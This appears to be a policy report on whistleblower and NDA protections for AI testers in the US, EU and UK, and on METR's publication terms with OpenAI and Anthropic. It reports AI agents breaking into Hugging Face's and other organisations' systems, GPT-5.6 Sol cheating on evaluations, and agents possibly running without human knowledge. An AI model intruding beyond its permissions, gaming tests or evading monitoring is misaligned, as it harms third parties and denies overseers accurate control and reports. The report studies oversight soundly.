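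The defence amendment would probably give the same result. The Great American AI Act would not protect her, because she is not an employee and, on the Forum's reading, is not reporting a breach of a federal AI law. The older federal laws don't protect her either, because the trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law and the SEC's rule requires a possible breach of securities law.

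None of the measures protects the newspaper interview. The interview could also weaken a paid tester's claim that the company dropped her because of her earlier reports. The company could say that it dropped her for talking to the press, and it would win if it proved convincingly that it would have dropped her even without the reports. A paid tester considering all three steps would be safer if she kept dated copies of her reports to officials and waited before approaching a journalist.

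Congress could bring volunteers under the federal bill with a small amendment. It could add unpaid advisers to the people the bill covers, as SB 1047 did, and broaden the definition of "employer" to include any company that accepts their work. The amendment would also have to name loss of access as a form of retaliation, because volunteers have no wages to recover.

### Arguments for and against

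Supporters argue that insiders often see dangers before regulators do, and before any law forbids them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* quotes a letter in which 22 organisations made this case for S. 1792. They cited engineers who had exposed the release of powerful models without proper safeguards, and former staff who had revealed data on digital harms to young people. These cases show that insiders can provide useful information, but also that some speak out without a special law. Nobody has measured how many others stay silent, and the case for the bill depends on that number.

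Business groups replied that existing law already protected whistleblowers in California well enough. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet cited a state law on unsafe working conditions and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Neither is a good substitute, because the state law covers dangers to workers and Sarbanes-Oxley covers fraud. An employee who reported a danger to the public that broke no law would usually be protected by neither.

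Their objection to vague standards is stronger. They argued that researchers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a risk, and that a company can't tell from a phrase like "specific and substantial danger" which activities are reportable. Workers face the same uncertainty, because no court may have interpreted the words when they have to decide whether to speak. SB 53's figure of 50 people still requires an employee to predict how many people an accident might harm, although it looks more precise. Both SB 53 and S. 1792 reduce the problem by protecting people who had good reasons for their concerns but turn out to be wrong.

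The groups also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might steal the risk summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services. A whistleblower's report could be just as sensitive, for example if it explained how to defeat a model's safeguards. SB 53 addresses this risk fairly well by exempting employees' reports from public records requests and directing officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sharing them. S. 1792 has no comparable rules, although it would protect reports to any of the 535 members of Congress. A secure channel for technical details would address much of this concern without narrowing workers' rights.

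Other critics think that the laws promise more than they provide. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still welcomes SB 53's secure reporting channel and its notices to staff. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. The criticism is fair in the case of outside testers. A red teamer who has heard that California protects AI whistleblowers could easily take a risk in the false belief that the law covers her, and would have been safer knowing that she had no protection. Developers could prevent this mistake by stating in each tester's agreement whether SB 53 applies to her.

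### Prospects in Congress

S. 1792 has made little progress. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it and its House companion, H.R. 3460, as "introduced" in June 2026, 13 months after Grassley introduced the Senate version. The Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions is responsible for S. 1792.

The defence bill is the proposal's best chance this year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, has no AI whistleblower section in its titles on procurement and research. Such a section would fit better elsewhere, perhaps in the final division, "Other Matters". Many of the senators' amendments to the defence bill never become law, so testers cannot rely on this one unless it is in the version the president signs.

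The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. The bill's limits on state law are especially contentious. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill.

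In July, Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced that he, Trahan and four colleagues had turned part of the draft into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and would require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The whistleblower rules were in a separate section of the June draft, so Congress could easily pass the audit rules without them. If it did, more outsiders would examine developers' models, still with no federal protection written for them.

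Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to consider the bill in September and to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Bills that have not become law by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. All of these proposals have support from both parties, which should help them survive the change of majority. Sponsors could also easily extend the bills to unpaid testers when they reintroduce them, before committees start negotiating the text.

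## Protections in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European Union law protects many outside testers and advisers, including volunteers, whom American law leaves out, but mainly when they report lawbreaking. British law also protects people who report dangers that break no law, but usually only if they count as workers. Both systems can override an NDA, and both protect some disclosures to the press and the public, which California's SB 53 and the federal bills do not.

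### Who the EU's Whistleblower Directive covers

The EU Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law. It covers anyone who learned of a breach through work and could suffer retaliation for reporting it. This includes employees, the self-employed, volunteers, unpaid trainees, shareholders, board members, and people who work under a company's contractors or suppliers. It also covers former workers and people who discover a breach while negotiating a contract.

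A person can report a breach at an organisation other than the one that pays them. For example, a chatbot rater employed by a vendor can report the developer whose model she rates, provided she came into contact with the developer through her work.

The Directive also protects organisations that a whistleblower owns or works for. If someone at a European evaluation organisation reported a developer, and the developer responded by ending the organisation's access, the organisation could claim protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Senate doesn't clearly offer this protection.

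The report must concern a breach in one of the areas listed in the Directive, such as product safety, public health, consumer protection or data protection. Under the Directive, a breach includes acts that defeat the purpose of the rules in these areas as well as acts that break them. A tester who turns out to be wrong is still protected if she had reasonable grounds to believe that what she reported was true.

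Testers have to rely on the national laws that implement the Directive, and these vary. In a guide for whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch write that every member state had adopted such a law by July 2025, but that a 2024 Commission report found several inadequate, including on retaliation. A tester should therefore check her own country's law before relying on the Directive's text.

### The three reporting routes

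The first route is an internal reporting channel, which companies with at least 50 workers must have. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it what they are doing about it within three months of acknowledging it. They must open the channel to their own workers but may exclude freelancers and volunteers, so an outside tester may have no internal route.

A whistleblower can also go straight to a public authority without telling the company. The authority has the same deadlines as the company, except that it can take up to six months to respond when it has good reason.

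The third route is to go public, which the Directive protects in two situations. The first is when the person has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. Reporting only to the company is not enough. The second is when she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would risk retaliation or achieve little. Some member states also have separate press laws that protect people who go directly to a journalist.

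Someone who follows one of these routes has not legally broken her NDA, as long as she reasonably believed that she had to disclose the information to reveal the breach. This protection also covers trade secrets. For example, a tester could publish a dangerous fault and the evidence for it, but not the company's unrelated product plans. A whistleblower also isn't liable for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime, such as hacking.

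The Directive makes retaliation much easier to prove. The tester must show that she made a report and then suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company must prove that it had a good reason for its action. Under SB 53, by contrast, an employee must first show that her report contributed to the company's action.

This presumption could help a red-team member who stops receiving invitations after criticising a developer. The Directive's definition of retaliation covers omissions, and its examples include blacklisting, loss of business and early termination of a contract for services. She would still have to show a loss, which is difficult when the developer never promised her any work.

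No contract can waive or limit these rights, including one that sends disputes to arbitration. OpenAI's old exit agreement, which required lifelong secrecy and private arbitration, could not have stopped a covered person from making a protected report. But the Directive covers disclosures of breaches, not criticism in general, so it would not protect the Wren tester's opinion that the company releases products before it understands them.

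### What Article 87 of the AI Act adds

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 87, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*. Before then, a tester had to fit her concern into another area, such as product safety.

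The EU amended the Act just before that date, on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 87 is unchanged, since the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95. The delays it introduced mainly concern the duties for "high-risk" systems.

Those delays still affect what people can report. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the high-risk duties start 16 months later for the uses listed in the Act and 12 months later for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include screening job applicants. Until December 2027, someone who finds that a screening tool rejects older candidates can't point to a current breach of those duties, though she may be able to use other laws, such as those on data protection.

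Testers of the most powerful general-purpose models are in a better position. The Act requires developers of these models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning dangers that could cause large-scale harm. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, even if no rule mentions that danger. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate protection against cyberattacks.

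They also point out that it is unclear whether the law protects someone who reports a risk from a model the company uses only internally. Legal experts disagree about a similar question, whether the AI Act applies to two incidents last summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's entry into three outside organisations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, asked both companies for information, including about external evaluation. A tester who had foreseen either incident would have faced the same uncertainty, although she would have needed only reasonable grounds to think the Act covered it.

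The Act applies to developers outside Europe if they put their models on the EU market, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The whistleblower protection is narrower. Koivula and Koch read it as covering testers who are based in the EU, even under a foreign contract, or who work elsewhere under an EU contract. A tester in Nairobi with a Californian contract probably has no protection, even if the model she tests is sold in Paris.

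### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission established Artificial Intelligence Act whistleblower tool*. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models had recommended such a dedicated channel.

According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, anyone with a professional connection to a developer can send a report and documents anonymously, in any EU language. A secure inbox lets the AI Office ask questions without learning who the person is. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office sends confirmation within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

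The tool offered anonymity but no legal protection for its first eight months. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission's warning that the law did not yet protect people who broke an NDA by reporting a possible breach of the Act. That protection began on 2 August 2026. The Directive treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority, and people who report anonymously remain protected if the company later identifies them. This matters to testers because their findings are often easy to trace back to them.

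The Commission doesn't appear to have published figures on how many people have used the tool or on the outcomes of their reports. The Directive calls for member states to provide yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, but sets no such duty for the AI Office.

People with no professional connection to a developer, such as ordinary users, can use the European Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires their names and contact details.

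### The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

The Code's safety chapter is fairly weak on whistleblowing. It asks developers of the most powerful models to promote a healthy "risk culture" and gives examples. One is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. Another is reminding workers of the company's whistleblowing policy every year. Since these are only examples, a company could argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them.

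The terms for outside evaluators are stronger. Before release, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable. After release, they must give some independent evaluators free access for research on systemic risks. Signatories promise not to sue these evaluators or cut off their access because of their tests or what they publish, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing users' data and following the company's procedure for disclosing faults.

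Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would make the danger worse. The promise covers research after release, so an evaluator with early access under an NDA can't assume that it applies to her. But she could ask for the same limit in her own contract, and a company that has signed the Code would find it awkward to claim that the limit is unworkable.

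### Whom British whistleblowing law protects

The UK left the EU's legal system at the end of 2020, a year before the deadline for adopting the Directive, and kept its own older law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998. The Act protects "workers", including employees, agency staff and freelancers who must do the work personally and are not running a business with the company as their client. It generally excludes volunteers and people who are genuinely in business for themselves.

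The courts have widened this definition slightly. In 2019 the Supreme Court extended the protection to a judge, Claire Gilham, who was not a worker in the usual sense, because excluding her violated her human rights. In 2024 an appeal tribunal told a lower tribunal to reconsider whether the same reasoning could cover Nigel MacLennan, an unpaid trustee of the British Psychological Society. But in 2025 the Court of Appeal refused to extend the protection to an applicant for a council job. An unpaid adviser to an AI developer could rely on MacLennan's case, but might have to pay for years of litigation to learn whether the argument succeeds.

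The Act covers reports of danger to anyone's health or safety, crimes, breaches of legal duties, environmental damage and cover-ups. A worker who reports a danger must reasonably believe that it exists and that reporting it is in the public interest. She doesn't have to show that it is unlawful or that it could injure 50 people, as she might have to under SB 53.

A whistleblower in the UK can report to her employer, a lawyer, or anyone on an official list that includes regulators and members of Parliament. The UK has no single regulator for AI, so she would have to find one responsible for the type of harm, such as the Information Commissioner for misuse of personal data.

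A worker who goes public must meet stricter conditions to be protected. She must believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must show that publishing was reasonable in the circumstances. Normally she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a listed regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence if she did. The rules are looser for exceptionally serious failures, though the ban on personal gain still applies.

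UK law voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind researchers in London object to their old contracts. Under this rule, Google's lifelong ban on criticism can't stop them from telling a regulator about a danger, but it could still stop them from saying in an interview that the company has lost its way.

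### The new limits on NDAs

Britain's recent laws on NDAs deal with crime, harassment and discrimination. Since October 2025, NDAs cannot stop victims of crime from telling certain people what happened, including the police, lawyers, support services and close family. The Employment Rights Act 2025 also voids clauses that stop workers from talking about harassment or discrimination at work, but that rule did not take effect immediately.

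On 24 November 2026 the government announced that it would speed up and widen these changes. According to *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), victims of crime will be able to speak to anyone, including the media, from January 2027, even if they have signed an NDA. New NDAs between workers and employers will not be able to stop people from speaking about harassment they experience or witness at work. The government will set out plans for freelancers in 2027.

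Suppose a company engineer harasses a freelance red teamer at a testing event in London in February. She can talk about it publicly if what he did was a crime. Otherwise, her NDA may still bind her, although an employee who saw the incident and signed the same terms that month could describe it freely.

In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*, the Liberal Democrat MP Moran (2026) welcomed how quickly the government had acted but warned that it still had to deliver. She had asked the prime minister for these changes a week earlier. *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals* (So, 2026) reports that, after the announcement, the solicitors' regulator for England and Wales repeated that it opposes the improper use of NDAs. A solicitor who uses an NDA to discourage someone from going to a regulator risks professional discipline, so a tester who receives such a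 threat can complain about the solicitor as well as the company.

None of these changes protects someone who wants to warn the public about a dangerous AI model.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams's call to protect AI insiders

Two days after the announcement, Sarah Wynn-Williams, the former Facebook director whom Meta has barred from promoting her memoir, gave the annual Orwell Lecture in London. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, she asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ban NDAs altogether and to release people from those they had already signed. She argued that parliaments, the press and the courts are outside the technology companies, and that "the people who know are on the inside".

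She makes a good point about existing agreements. The government's rule on workplace harassment applies to new NDAs, so it would leave older ones in place. A similar rule for AI that covered only future contracts would not help people who joined AI companies several years ago and know how those companies made their early safety decisions.

A complete ban on NDAs would go too far, since it would also expose users' private conversations and details of unrepaired security flaws. Her case does not require one, because Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement, and Parliament could void such clauses for matters of public safety without affecting ordinary confidentiality. The Guardian traces the restrictions to the severance agreement she signed on leaving, although Wilkins writes that she signed the non-disparagement terms when she joined.

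Meta strongly disputes both the book and her lawsuit against the company, saying that the book contains several false claims and that she is using the case to sell more copies. The order against her is an interim ruling by an arbitrator, which doesn't settle whether the book is accurate. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* adds that Meta tried and failed to stop the book's publication.

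The order affects more than what she says about the book. Earlier this year she sat in silence on stage at the Hay literary festival, on legal advice. In a Guardian essay quoted by Wilkins, she describes rehearsing sentences in case a word prompts another legal letter: "You begin, without ever meaning to, to censor yourself." This is one person's account, written during a lawsuit, but researchers have found the same excess caution among workers with unenforceable noncompetes.

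British whistleblowing law might not have helped her even if it applied to her contract. It protects a public disclosure only if it is not made for personal gain, and a memoir earns royalties. An AI researcher who published a safety concern without payment would have a stronger claim.

### A freelance red teamer and an unpaid adviser

Suppose a developer is about to launch Osprey, an invented general-purpose model powerful enough to fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. Its filter against questions about chemical weapons fails one time in five, and the company has decided not to delay the launch to fix it. A self-employed red teamer measured the failure rate, and an unpaid member of the company's advisory council saw it in a presentation. Both have signed NDAs and want to publish the figure.

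In the EU, the Directive explicitly covers the red teamer. It probably covers the adviser as a volunteer, although the company could argue that attending a few meetings isn't work. Both have reasonable grounds to believe that the launch would breach the duty to mitigate systemic risks.

Their safest course is to report to the AI Office first. If the Office takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in a justified case, they can publish. If the launch were a week away, they could publish at once, since the danger would arguably be imminent, but they would be relying on a court to agree later that they had reasonably believed this. Either way, they should publish the failure rate and leave out the prompts that defeat the filter, which the public doesn't need to understand the breach.

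If the company then cancelled the red teamer's contract, it would have to prove that it had a good reason. The same rule would apply if the adviser lost his seat, but he could expect little compensation because the position was unpaid.

In the UK, the red teamer's rights depend on how she works. If she tests for the developer two weeks a year and has a dozen other clients, the developer is her customer and the 1998 Act doesn't protect her. If she has worked for it four days a week for a year, under its direction and with no right to send a substitute, a tribunal could well decide that she is a worker, whatever her contract calls her. As a worker, she could report the danger without showing that anyone had broken the law. To stay protected if she published, she would normally have to raise the danger with the company or a listed regulator first, and she could lose that protection by selling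 the story to a newspaper.

The adviser would have to persuade a tribunal to extend the reasoning in MacLennan's case from a charity's trustee to a company's adviser. He and the red teamer could also argue that the public interest in the figure outweighs the company's right to confidentiality. English courts sometimes accept this argument, but the two would probably learn whether it had succeeded only after the company had sued them.

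A British developer could remove most of this uncertainty by contract. Its NDA could let testers and advisers disclose information publicly under the same conditions the Directive sets, whether or not they are workers.

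## Securing the right to publish a commissioned evaluation

Whistleblower law can help an evaluator who has found a breach or a serious danger. In most evaluations, the evaluator finds neither and wants to publish a full report, including the dull or reassuring results. The law offers little help with that, so what the public can read depends largely on the contract.

METR, one of the four organisations in OpenAI's embedded programme, is the best guide to these contracts because it often discloses the terms it accepted. The nonprofit studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. When it tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, it worked under NDAs and had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Its terms have since improved, but unevenly.

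### What to settle before starting

An evaluator should agree on the scope first, because a company that chooses the questions can shape a report without editing it. The contract should name the questions, the models and the period that the evaluator will examine. It should also let the evaluator tell readers what the company did not allow it to examine.

Access determines how much the evaluator can check for itself. The evaluator may need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, the model's chain of thought, internal records, or time with the staff who built the model. Where it has to rely on what the company says, it should be free to publish those statements, at least in summary.

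Compensation includes free use of a model as well as fees. An evaluator that refuses money may still accept free use, and a large investigation can need a great deal of it. No compensation should depend on the findings, and the evaluator should disclose all of it.

The contract should limit the grounds for redactions and the time allowed for them, and specify who decides when the two sides disagree. Changes of tone need a separate rule because, unlike deleting a secret number, changing "serious" to "notable" protects only the company's reputation. An evaluator can fairly safely invite comments on tone if the contract allows it to ignore them.

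The evaluator also needs permission to describe these terms, since readers can't otherwise tell how much weight the report deserves. Finally, the contract should cover what happens if the company withdraws halfway. The evaluator may want to publish whatever it learned from public sources, or at least to disclose that an assessment began.

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before the work starts, when it can still decline the job with little loss. METR used outside lawyers for its largest exercise, a pilot with four developers. Neal & Leroy (2026) advised it on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. A lone red teamer can rarely afford outside lawyers, but can ask for terms that METR has already obtained.

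### Reports that OpenAI had to approve

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5 before it came out in August 2025. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed what METR had redacted: details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI six days before publication. He wrote that none of this affected the conclusions or the tone.

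The checklist matters because METR could not see how OpenAI had trained the model and had to rely on the company's assurances about certain facts. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on similar terms that November, it published a summary of the assurances it had relied on. One, which METR had not verified, was that OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. In another entry, METR reported only that OpenAI had shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast. Readers can see that the forecast depends partly on this information, but they cannot judge the information itself.

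Even a small cut can affect an important passage, as happened in October 2025 with METR's review of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain the model for dangerous purposes, and asked METR to review its methods. OpenAI wanted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the testing, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine.

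METR considered six of the 17 recommendations urgent, and thought that OpenAI had fully implemented five. The sixth was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model's dangerous capabilities count as "High". OpenAI replied that it had internal thresholds for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them. METR published this criticism. However, OpenAI asked it to remove, from the same discussion, a reference to differences between the published research paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR disclosed the edit in a footnote, so readers know that the draft differed, but not how.

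METR (2026) gave the clearest account of the legal position in its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge the conclusions. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

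METR reports that it made no changes it considered problematic, so the understanding seems to have worked. But the understanding depends on the people who reached it, who may leave or change their minds. If OpenAI never intends to block a conclusion, it would lose nothing by committing to that in the contract.

OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. METR reported that it had caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The cheating made Sol's abilities hard to measure. METR's estimate of the task length Sol could complete half the time ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

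But overall, METR did not think that Sol was significantly beyond the state of the art or had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. Its reports on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found little risk of the kinds it examined. The published reports therefore don't show what OpenAI would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

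Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models and asks METR to review parts of them. In May, METR (2026) published its view that the February report's section on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its models were used, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Anthropic may have found criticism of its own argument easier to accept than the disclosure of something new.

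These reviews also let an outsider judge what a company has cut from its own report. For Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts and found the redactions justified on balance. Readers still couldn't see the missing text, but they had the opinion of an outside reviewer who had read it.

A company can avoid this check by leaving evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the survey and internal tests, which Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest of that evidence was appropriate.

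### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR had much more freedom in a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

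METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. No company had a right to approve the public report, but the companies received a draft as a courtesy a week before the planned publication date. METR made only minor changes in response, to correct details or add information.

METR could therefore publish its overall conclusion even if a company disliked it, but the companies could remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that it did not note the removal of some interesting supporting details.

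METR also held back voluntarily. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and dropped some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a greater loss because anyone deciding which company to trust or regulate first would want them.

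The pilot agreements also allowed silent exit, meaning a company could withdraw from an assessment without the public learning that it had taken part. It could do so for any reason until it approved the release of its non-public information. Because the private report came before that approval, a company could have read METR's findings about it and then withdrawn silently.

If companies with bad results are more likely to withdraw, the published reports will look better than the full set of assessments. Suppose an evaluator writes separate reports on ten companies, four of which do badly. If three of those four withdraw, the public sees seven reports, only one of which is bad, and the share of bad results falls from 40% to about 14%. Readers can't correct for this because they don't know that ten companies started.

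If a company withdrew from a joint report like METR's, the report would lose that company's evidence and might make the industry look safer than it was. The right to withdraw also gives companies some bargaining power, because an evaluator that has spent weeks studying a company may soften a passage to keep it in the report. There is no sign that any company withdrew from METR's pilot or threatened to, although the terms would have let a withdrawal stay secret.

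METR explains that it offered silent exit partly because its work depends on good relationships with companies. Without it, four competitors might well have refused to take part in a first attempt, and a report with this weakness is more useful than no report. Later rounds could reduce the bias fairly easily if the evaluator published the number of companies that started, or allowed silent exit only until a company received its private report. Companies may object to having the number published, because there are so few leading developers that readers could guess which had left.

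### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI let outsiders investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in more detail than most such reports. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

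The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and METR added the seventh at OpenAI's request. OpenAI also set the dates the investigators could examine. The investigators could not assess whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had responded. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available to its own researchers either.

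METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's API. Three people could not read so much material in the time they had, so they used the credits to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. METR listed this as a limitation of its work, since it could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the main terms of the engagement, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It removed some figures and some background on how it had trained and used the main model. It also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases.

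METR worked with OpenAI on wording to describe redactions where they occurred. OpenAI also gave more general comments, and in response METR made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

METR knew while drafting that the report might discourage developers from calling in outside researchers after the next serious incident, and it admits that this "impacted judgment calls" about drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. A reader might reasonably trust the specific findings more than the overall impression, because OpenAI's comments and METR's own caution probably affected emphasis more than facts.

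OpenAI also published its own report, which drew partly on METR's investigation. METR did not see that report beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims. An evaluator in this position should make sure its contract lets it publicly correct the company if the company overstates what the evaluator confirmed.

The table compares the terms of these engagements.

| METR's engagement | Company's control over publication | What changed or went missing |
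|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5**, August 2025 | Approval of the report | Details of assurances, reasoning extracts, background on an interim report |
| **gpt-oss**, October 2025 | Approval of the report | A reference to an unpublished draft |
| **Frontier Risk Report**, May 2026 | Approval of non-public information only; silent exit | Supporting details, some without a note |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, June 2026 | Approval of the report | Nothing that METR considered problematic |
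| **Hugging Face incident**, August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information, except the main terms | Some figures, many direct extracts, background on a model |

METR's publication terms improved unevenly. A month after it published a report that no company could veto, it again needed OpenAI's approval for a report on a single model. The terms may have differed because the earlier report drew on evidence from four companies, which is easier to combine and anonymise than evidence about one new product.

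### What a redaction summary statement tells a reader

The *Frontier Risk Report* and the August investigation both begin with a redaction summary statement, in which the evaluator publicly states whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions. In both, METR states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from what it notes in the text.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a company's monitoring system catches most misbehaviour by its AI agents. Before publication, the company removes the number of agents it runs, the fact that the monitor was switched off for two weeks, and an engineer's remark that nobody reads the alerts. The number of agents has no bearing on the conclusion, so the evaluator can ignore its removal. The two-week shutdown does, so the evaluator has to note the omission in the text or qualify the conclusion. The engineer's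 remark is a harder case, because many readers would have found it the most revealing line in the report, but an evaluator who regards it as an anecdote can let it go without a note.

In a clean statement, the evaluator confirms that it knows what the company removed and doesn't think any important removal went unmentioned. Readers can't get that assurance from a company's own report. The statement may also give the evaluator some leverage, because a company that insists on cutting something important will lose its clean statement. This works only if the company can't edit the statement, so the contract needs to prohibit such edits.

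The company may have removed a lot even when the statement is clean. Readers also can't tell from the statement whether there was evidence that the company never supplied, or whether the evaluator softened passages itself. The statement covers only the agreed questions. OpenAI's response to the incident was outside the scope of the August investigation, so METR could have issued the same statement even if OpenAI had removed something embarrassing about its response.

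The evaluator decides what is important, and METR calls its own judgement in the May report subjective. METR could make later statements more informative, without revealing secrets, by adding how many passages each company removed and on what grounds.

### Whether these evaluations are independent

Some readers refused to call the August report independent because OpenAI had limited its scope, could redact it, and would decide whether to invite METR again. Common Dreams, a news site, quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argued that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with evaluators such as METR. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman in September, asking about the restrictions on independent investigators, among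 other things.

METR accepted terms like these because it thinks developers should be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading further. It considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental leaks. It also wants to try out different kinds of evaluation now, before adding the friction of formal oversight. In August it pointed out that OpenAI had shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and brought in outsiders while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public.

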